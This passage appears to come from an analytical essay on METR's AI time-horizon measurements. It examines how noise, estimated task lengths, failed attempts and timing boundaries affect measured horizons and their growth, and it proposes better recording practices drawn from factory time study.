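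Noise affects the recent trend because it inflates some models' horizons and not others. METR found no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5. Correcting for noise by reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% would remove 0.4 to 0.7 doublings. That is 3 to 5% of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2, but between a quarter and two fifths of the roughly 1.7 doublings from GPT-5 (214 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours).

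The choice of tasks can matter just as much. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mostly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times, including the information from failed attempts, through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which is less than two weeks at the latest pace. The confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. This small increase makes sense because METR's intervals were already wide from the limited choice of tasks.

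An error that is the same for every task can't change the doubling time, whatever the data look like, so the 2.3-fold shift in the level from a systematic error isn't separate evidence that the trend is robust.

Counting failed attempts is a better test of whether the trend changes, because its effect can differ between short and long tasks. It raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the earliest model had the smallest increase and the latest had the largest, the difference would add only 0.2 doublings over the whole period. Ignoring failures therefore seems to have affected METR's level much more than its trend. But this may not hold for the longest tasks, because many of them have no timed attempts to correct.

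The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If people's speed rose gradually with task length, the effect would be modest. HCAST tasks run from one minute to 30 hours, or nearly 11 doublings. If the people doing the longest tasks were twice as fast as those doing the shortest, with a steady change in between, γ would be about 1.09 and the true doubling time would be about 8% shorter than the measured one. The effect could be much larger for recent models if the stronger people worked only on the very longest tasks.

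### Could errors in long tasks explain the acceleration?

Kwa argues that even an error that varies with task length shouldn't affect the doubling time much, because the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, and the error grew steadily along the scale, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time by about 8%. Correcting a tenfold error would lengthen it from seven months to more than nine.

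Tom Cunningham's objection concerns an error confined to one part of the scale. A consistent mistake in the lengths of the long, untimed tasks would affect only the latest part of the trend. Kwa's argument supports the average growth rate since 2019, but not comparisons between one year and the next.

Much of the recent interest is in that comparison. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. After TH1.1 came out, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

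A fairly small error in task lengths could produce the 2025 acceleration. At 210 days per doubling, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, and at 135 days it grows 6.5-fold. If the lengths of the tasks that set the horizon were overstated by twice as large a factor at the end of the year as at the start, that would account for the whole difference. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that frontier models' horizons passed through in 2025, so a few wrong lengths could have mattered.

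There is some direct evidence that long estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours. The hard version should take at least as long as the easy one, so at least one estimate must be wrong by a good margin. But this is a single task, and independent mistakes mostly cancel out across tasks.

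A larger error would be needed to explain the growth up to late 2026. If horizons had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, they would have reached 12 hours after 19 months, but GPT-6 Astra's is about 40 hours. To remove all the acceleration, the lengths of tasks near 40 hours would have to be overestimated by a factor of about 3.3 relative to those near 110 minutes.

With the noise that METR measured, about one estimate in eight would be that much too long. But if the errors on the 26 estimated tasks were independent, the average estimate would almost never be that much too long. An error that large in the average would need a common cause, such as estimators who all imagine a slower worker than the people METR timed. METR's timed lengths could also be too short, because it counts only successes, and this could explain part of the gap. In the simple model with an eight-hour limit,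 that bias halved the recorded length of an eight-hour task. If it also halved METR's timed lengths, the estimates would need to be only about 1.7 times too long to explain the rest of the gap.

Switching from timed task lengths to longer estimates also raises horizons only once, after which they grow at their old pace. To keep growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold, the estimates would have to overstate task lengths by another factor of about three every year. The switch is therefore a weaker explanation for fast growth in 2024, 2025 and 2026 than for fast growth in 2025 alone.

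Nguyen and Fithian's results give another reason to doubt that a timing error explains everything. Above 30 minutes, AI difficulty rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time. If METR had started overestimating lengths at some point on the scale, the line should become flatter there, because the estimated times would rise without the tasks getting much harder. The fitted curve has no apparent bend of this kind, although it rests on few tasks at the longest lengths and doesn't include those in TH2. METR may also have given longer estimates to tasks it expected AI to find hard, which would keep the line straight.

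Trends on other benchmarks are weaker evidence for METR's trend than they might seem. METR compared horizons across several domains, and some people cite the similar growth rates as a sign that its trend is robust. In a reply to this argument at Transformer, Witkin says that annotators guessed many of the task lengths on the other benchmarks too, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them. If people tend to misjudge long task times in the same way, several benchmarks could show the same wrong trend.

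The long-run doubling time of six to seven months seems robust to plausible timing errors. The evidence that growth has sped up since 2024 is fairly good, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain. A doubling time of 3.6 months could really be five months or more if the estimated task lengths are about double the true ones.

### When the standard for success changes too

A stricter end boundary can change the agents' results as well as the human times. The effect on the trend depends on whether the stricter standard is as hard for newer models to meet as it was for older ones.

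If a reviewer's standard lowers an agent's log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by d at every task length, the horizon falls by d/β doublings. In the earlier example, where the success rate fell from 50% to 25%, d is about 1.1, and the horizon falls by 1.8 doublings if the human time stays the same. If d is the same for every model, all the horizons fall by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. If d is half as large for a newer model, its horizon falls by 0.9 fewer doublings than the older model's, a difference equal to more than three months of progress at the latest pace. METR's merge study couldn't show whether d is growing or shrinking.

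The required success rate can matter even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with human success rates, which gives a doubling time of 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Most of that difference is weak evidence about the models, because the point where the AI and human curves cross is so unstable.

### Directions and sizes

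The table lists how each choice affects METR's published horizons, compared with the alternative.

| METR's choice | Effect on the level | Effect on the trend | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times newcomers instead of maintainers | Higher, by 5 to 18 times on short issues | Slower growth if the gap shrinks on longer tasks | Weak: four issues |
| Includes reading and submission time | Higher, mainly for horizons under an hour | Slower growth from minutes to hours, almost no effect now | Moderate for the overhead itself; its effect on horizons is only calculated |
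| Uses the geometric mean | About 20% lower | Little or none | Good |
| Ignores failed attempts | Lower; counting them adds 28 to 47% | Slightly slower growth, probably by less than 10% | Moderate, but weak for the longest tasks |
| Treats noisy lengths as exact | Higher for the newest models, perhaps by a third to two thirds | Faster recent growth | Weak: the correction is very uncertain |
| Estimates most of the longest tasks | Higher or lower | Possibly a large effect on recent growth, in either direction | Weak: few long tasks have measured times |
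| May give harder tasks to stronger people | Lower for the newest models | Slower growth | None |
| Accepts work that passes an automatic scorer | Higher, often by several times | Unclear | Moderate for the level, weak for the trend |
| Requires 50% success at every length | Depends on how often people succeed | Slower growth than with a human standard | Weak: the alternative is unstable |

Counting failures and removing noise would roughly offset each other in the latest horizon, but together they would make recent growth look slower. If counting failures raises Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 28 to 47% and removing noise lowers it by 25 to 40%, applying both gives 9 to 13 hours. For models released before Opus 4.5, the noise correction is close to zero, so their horizons would rise by 28 to 47%.

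## What a more faithful definition would record

When the clock should start and stop depends on what the time horizon is used for. Someone forecasting when AI could replace a maintainer needs to know how long the task takes the maintainer, while comparing this year's models with last year's mainly requires using the same rules in both years.

### An invented bug fix

In an invented task, a programmer who is new to a project has to fix a bug. The table divides the work into six phases and gives the minutes that count under each of three timing rules.

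| Phase | Fix alone | Instructions to passing score, environment prepared | Everything up to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions | – | 10 | 10 |
| Setting up the environment | – | – | 25 |
| Learning the code | – | 60 | 60 |
| Writing the fix | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Testing | – | 15 | 15 |
| Answering review | – | – | 20 |
| **Task length** | **40 min** | **125 min** | **170 min** |

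The longest total is 4.25 times the shortest, or 2.1 doublings. If every task had these proportions and the AI's results stayed the same, switching from the rule that gives the shortest total to the one that gives the longest would raise horizons by the same amount as 7.5 months of progress, if horizons double every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks probably have different proportions, though. Suppose the fix takes 40 hours instead of 40 minutes. If the other phases take no longer than before, the whole job is only 1.05 times as long as the fix. If testing and review grow in proportion to the fix, the whole job is 1.9 times as long. So no single factor converts horizons from one rule to another, and a reader who has only the final number can't work out what the horizon would be under a different rule.

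### Which minutes to count

Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon for tracking AI progress, and the 125-minute rule suits that purpose. The person and the AI do the same work from the same instructions, and an automatic scorer applies the same standard every year. Whether 125 minutes is the "right" length matters little, as long as the rule treats short and long tasks alike.

To forecast when AI could replace staff, we need to know how long those staff would take. People who share METR's graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer. An employee who knows the code and has it installed would skip two phases of the invented task and need only 85 minutes. A freelancer hired for this one bug would need all 170. In both cases, the AI's fix would also have to pass review. The 125-minute rule counts learning that an employee has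 already done and leaves out the review that an employer would insist on.

Many jobs also have no clear start. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that people at work sometimes don't know what task needs doing, and that their goals can change along the way. If timing starts when someone receives instructions, it misses work such as a morning spent deciding which bug to fix. Measuring tasks by price instead of hours might not help. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, though Kwa didn't know why.

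Estimating how much AI speeds up research requires timing the same kind of person working alone and working with AI. With AI, the clock has to start when the researcher begins writing the request and keep running through checking and repairs. Suppose a researcher who knows the code spends 10 minutes on the request, 20 checking the result and 15 repairing it. The total is 45 minutes instead of 85 working alone, a speed-up of 1.9 times, and none of those 45 minutes enters the time horizon. METR (2026) uses other methods for this purpose, such as automated analysis of agent transcripts, and OpenAI's November report includes a section on where researchers allocate their time. Even perfect records of single tasks wouldn't give the speed-up of research as a whole. In September, OpenAI wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments, because research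 has many potential bottlenecks.

A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government requires extra safeguards. Using time horizons for risk thresholds matters in practice because METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risks. If the worry is an AI acting without human help, the AI would have to set up its own environment but wouldn't need a reviewer's approval, since a program that steals passwords, for example, only has to work. In the invented task, that means counting everything except review, which comes to 150 minutes. A 50% success rate may also be too demanding for this purpose, because an attacker might need only one success in many attempts.

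A threshold in hours has to come with a timing rule. With the proportions in the table, a model with a 40-hour horizon under the 170-minute rule would have a horizon of about 9.4 hours if only the fix counted. A company could stay below a 40-hour threshold for another 7.5 months just by changing the timing rule.

#### A 33-fold disagreement

Numbers made for different purposes can look contradictory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from the OpenAI data and 41 times as long as those from the Google data. The METR-based horizons were converted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and were not METR's own measurements. Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead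 people about what AI can do now.

Different boundaries could explain much of the gap. If the companies' lengths covered only the fix and METR's ran from the instructions to a passing score, the difference would account for a factor of 3.1, based on the invented task. If 15% of the staff's requests were also impossible to complete as written, an agent would need 94% success on the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its 80% horizon about five times shorter on METR's curve with β = 0.6. Together, these two differences would make a factor of about 15 and leave a factor of about two unexplained in OpenAI's case.

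Those inputs are guesses, so they can't establish what caused the gap, but they make it hard to conclude from the gap alone that either measurement is wrong. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend. That is harder to explain this way, because a constant factor wouldn't affect the growth rate.

### Time study in factories

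Factories had to decide where jobs start and end long before AI evaluators did. The International Labour Office's *Introduction to Work Study* (fourth edition, 1992), a standard textbook, describes how an observer times a job with a stopwatch, first dividing it into elements, which are parts that are easy to recognize and time. The instant when one element ends and the next begins is called a break point, and the observer should be able to see or hear it, as when a finished part drops into a box. Observers separate elements that always take the same time from those whose time varies with the product, and a machine's running time from the time people spend setting it up, cleaning it or changing it over.

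Setup time gets its own figure because a factory sets up once per batch. If setting up a lathe takes 60 minutes and each part takes 5, a single part needs 65 minutes of work, but parts in a batch of a hundred average 5.6 minutes each.

Learning a codebase works in much the same way. In the invented task, setup and learning take 85 minutes, and everything else takes another 85. If someone fixes n bugs in the same code, the average length per bug is

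85 + 85/n minutes

That comes to 170 minutes for a single bug, 93.5 for each of ten and about 86 for each of a hundred. The newcomer and the maintainer are at opposite ends of this scale, and an evaluator who timed the phases separately could calculate a task length for anyone in between.

Time-study observers also rate a worker's pace. If they judge someone to be working at 125% of the standard pace, they count four observed minutes as five. Nobody can rate a programmer's pace by watching, but METR could estimate it from the baselines. If one person usually takes 80% as long as others on the tasks they share, a four-hour baseline from that person would count as five hours. This would help correct task lengths if stronger people do the harder tasks.

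The comparison with factories has important limits. An observer can time the same factory job repeatedly and average the results, but a programmer can fix a particular bug for the first time only once. METR has to time different people instead, so it can't easily separate differences between people from luck on the day.

Factories also settle on a method before they time it, so observers can discard anything that isn't a necessary part of the job, such as picking up a dropped tool. But finding the method is most of the work of fixing a hard bug. An observer who discarded every dead end would record only something like the 40-minute fix.

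The boundaries between phases are also harder to find. A programmer reads some code, tries a change, runs a test and goes back to reading, so learning, fixing and testing overlap. It would make more sense to record the total time spent in each phase, with an extra category for minutes that could belong to more than one.

For one-off jobs such as repairs, work-study practitioners use analytical estimating. They split the job into elements, use known times for the familiar ones and estimate the rest from experience. This would suit METR's longest tasks, where reading, setup and submission are familiar even if the main problem is new.

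### What to record and what it would cost

Time-stamping each phase of an attempt would be the most useful addition, because readers could add up the minutes that suit their purpose. METR did a small version of this when staff reviewed 50 recordings. Labeling all 2,529 hours of the original baselines at playback speed would cost about $126,000 at $50 an hour, the minimum that Lee says METR pays programmers. Factories use a cheaper method called work sampling, in which an observer notes what people are doing at random moments. If a phase takes a quarter of a recording, METR could estimate its share of the time to within about nine percentage points by checking 100 random moments. At 15 seconds per moment, doing this for all of HCAST's roughly 460 attempts would take about 190 hours.

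Recording phases would be useful for AI attempts too. Zhao cites an analysis by Hamilton that fitted survival curves to people and AI models. A shape parameter below 1 means the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and Hamilton's estimates were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Differences between tasks could also explain this pattern. Agents' logs could help separate the two explanations by showing whether an attempt failed while the agent was learning the code, writing the fix or testing it.

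Each baseline should also include what the person knew beforehand, such as whether they had used the project and its main tools. A questionnaire would collect this in a few minutes. METR publishes such information for its baseliners as a group, noting for example that those who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. But group averages can't show whether the person who set a task's length was new to its tools.

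The person and the AI should start from the same point. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) applies the usual reinforcement learning definition of an episode to AI agents: one complete attempt from a defined start state to success, failure or time-out. A human baseline needs an equally definite start. METR mostly meets this requirement already, though meeting it will be harder if agents bring notes from earlier work.

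Models and baseliners should also have to meet the same quality standard. Automatic scoring does this with little effort on HCAST, but applying a reviewer's standard takes much longer. METR launches about 1,000 runs per model, so at 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 250 hours. Reviewing one run for each of TH1.1's 228 tasks would take 57 hours. Reviewers would also need to judge the baseliners' work, and the measured time would have to include the time people spent making the requested changes.

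To learn how context affects longer tasks, METR could time newcomers and experienced people on the same subset of tasks. Having two people from each group do 20 four-hour tasks would take up to 320 hours and cost up to $16,000 at $50 an hour. Gaining the experience would add weeks of paid time, unless METR used its own staff's everyday work, as it did for its five internal issues. Alternatively, METR could have newcomers do several tasks in the same codebase in random order and measure how much faster they get.

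Keeping failed attempts would add almost no cost, since METR has already paid for them. METR publishes its raw data, and ErnestScribbler was able to include failures in the reanalysis. The reason for each failure is still missing, but a one-line exit question would supply it.

Estimated task lengths should be labeled wherever they appear. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) does something similar for whole benchmarks, using one symbol where people attempted every task, another where there are approximate annotations or human data on a sample, and a third where there are only estimates. Labeling individual tasks would take almost no work. METR could add the labels to the plots that Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing with time horizons, which show each task's human time against its difficulty for AI. Readers could then see whether the estimated tasks follow the same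 line as the timed ones. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining in their account of METR's November results, so METR already treats the subject as part of its method.

Better labels won't replace missing measurements, which are hard to collect for long tasks. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee expects METR to struggle to find experienced programmers for work lasting several weeks, because many would have to quit their day jobs.

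### Consistency against fidelity

Kwa has a good case that consistent timing rules matter most, which is also a reason to keep METR's rules as they are. Comparisons between models under the same rules are somewhat more precise than estimates of a single model's horizon, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks.

Spending more on better timing would leave METR less money for more tasks, which may well be the better use of it. Kwa writes that making tasks and timing people were both so expensive that the team did the minimum needed for a sufficiently robust result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. By comparison, switching the invented task from the 125-minute rule to the 170-minute rule changes its length by a factor of 1.36.

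Readers who miss the announcement of a new rule can also mistake its effect for progress by the newest models. A rule that raises measured horizons by a factor of 1.36 has the same effect as 1.6 months of growth at the latest pace. It may not be possible to correct the series afterwards by re-estimating every earlier model. When METR (2026) moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

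This last problem is much greater for new tasks than for new timing rules. If the timing rules changed, METR could give the old tasks new lengths and recalculate every horizon without running any model again. In March 2026, it lowered its published horizons after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. A stricter quality standard would be harder to apply to old results, because reviewers would need the old models' submissions.

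Keeping the rules the same also doesn't guarantee consistent measurements. The trend already combines horizons based mostly on measured times with horizons based mostly on estimates, without any announced change in what task length means.

METR could keep its current series and publish a second one that measures task length up to the point when the work is accepted. Statistical agencies often publish old and new versions of an index side by side when they revise it, so that users can see how the two relate. METR would need to compare tasks of many lengths, because the ratio between the two measurements probably changes as tasks get longer. Timing two newcomers and two experienced people on one 40-hour task, which is near the current frontier, could cost $8,000. Ten such tasks could cost $80,000, or more if some people failed.
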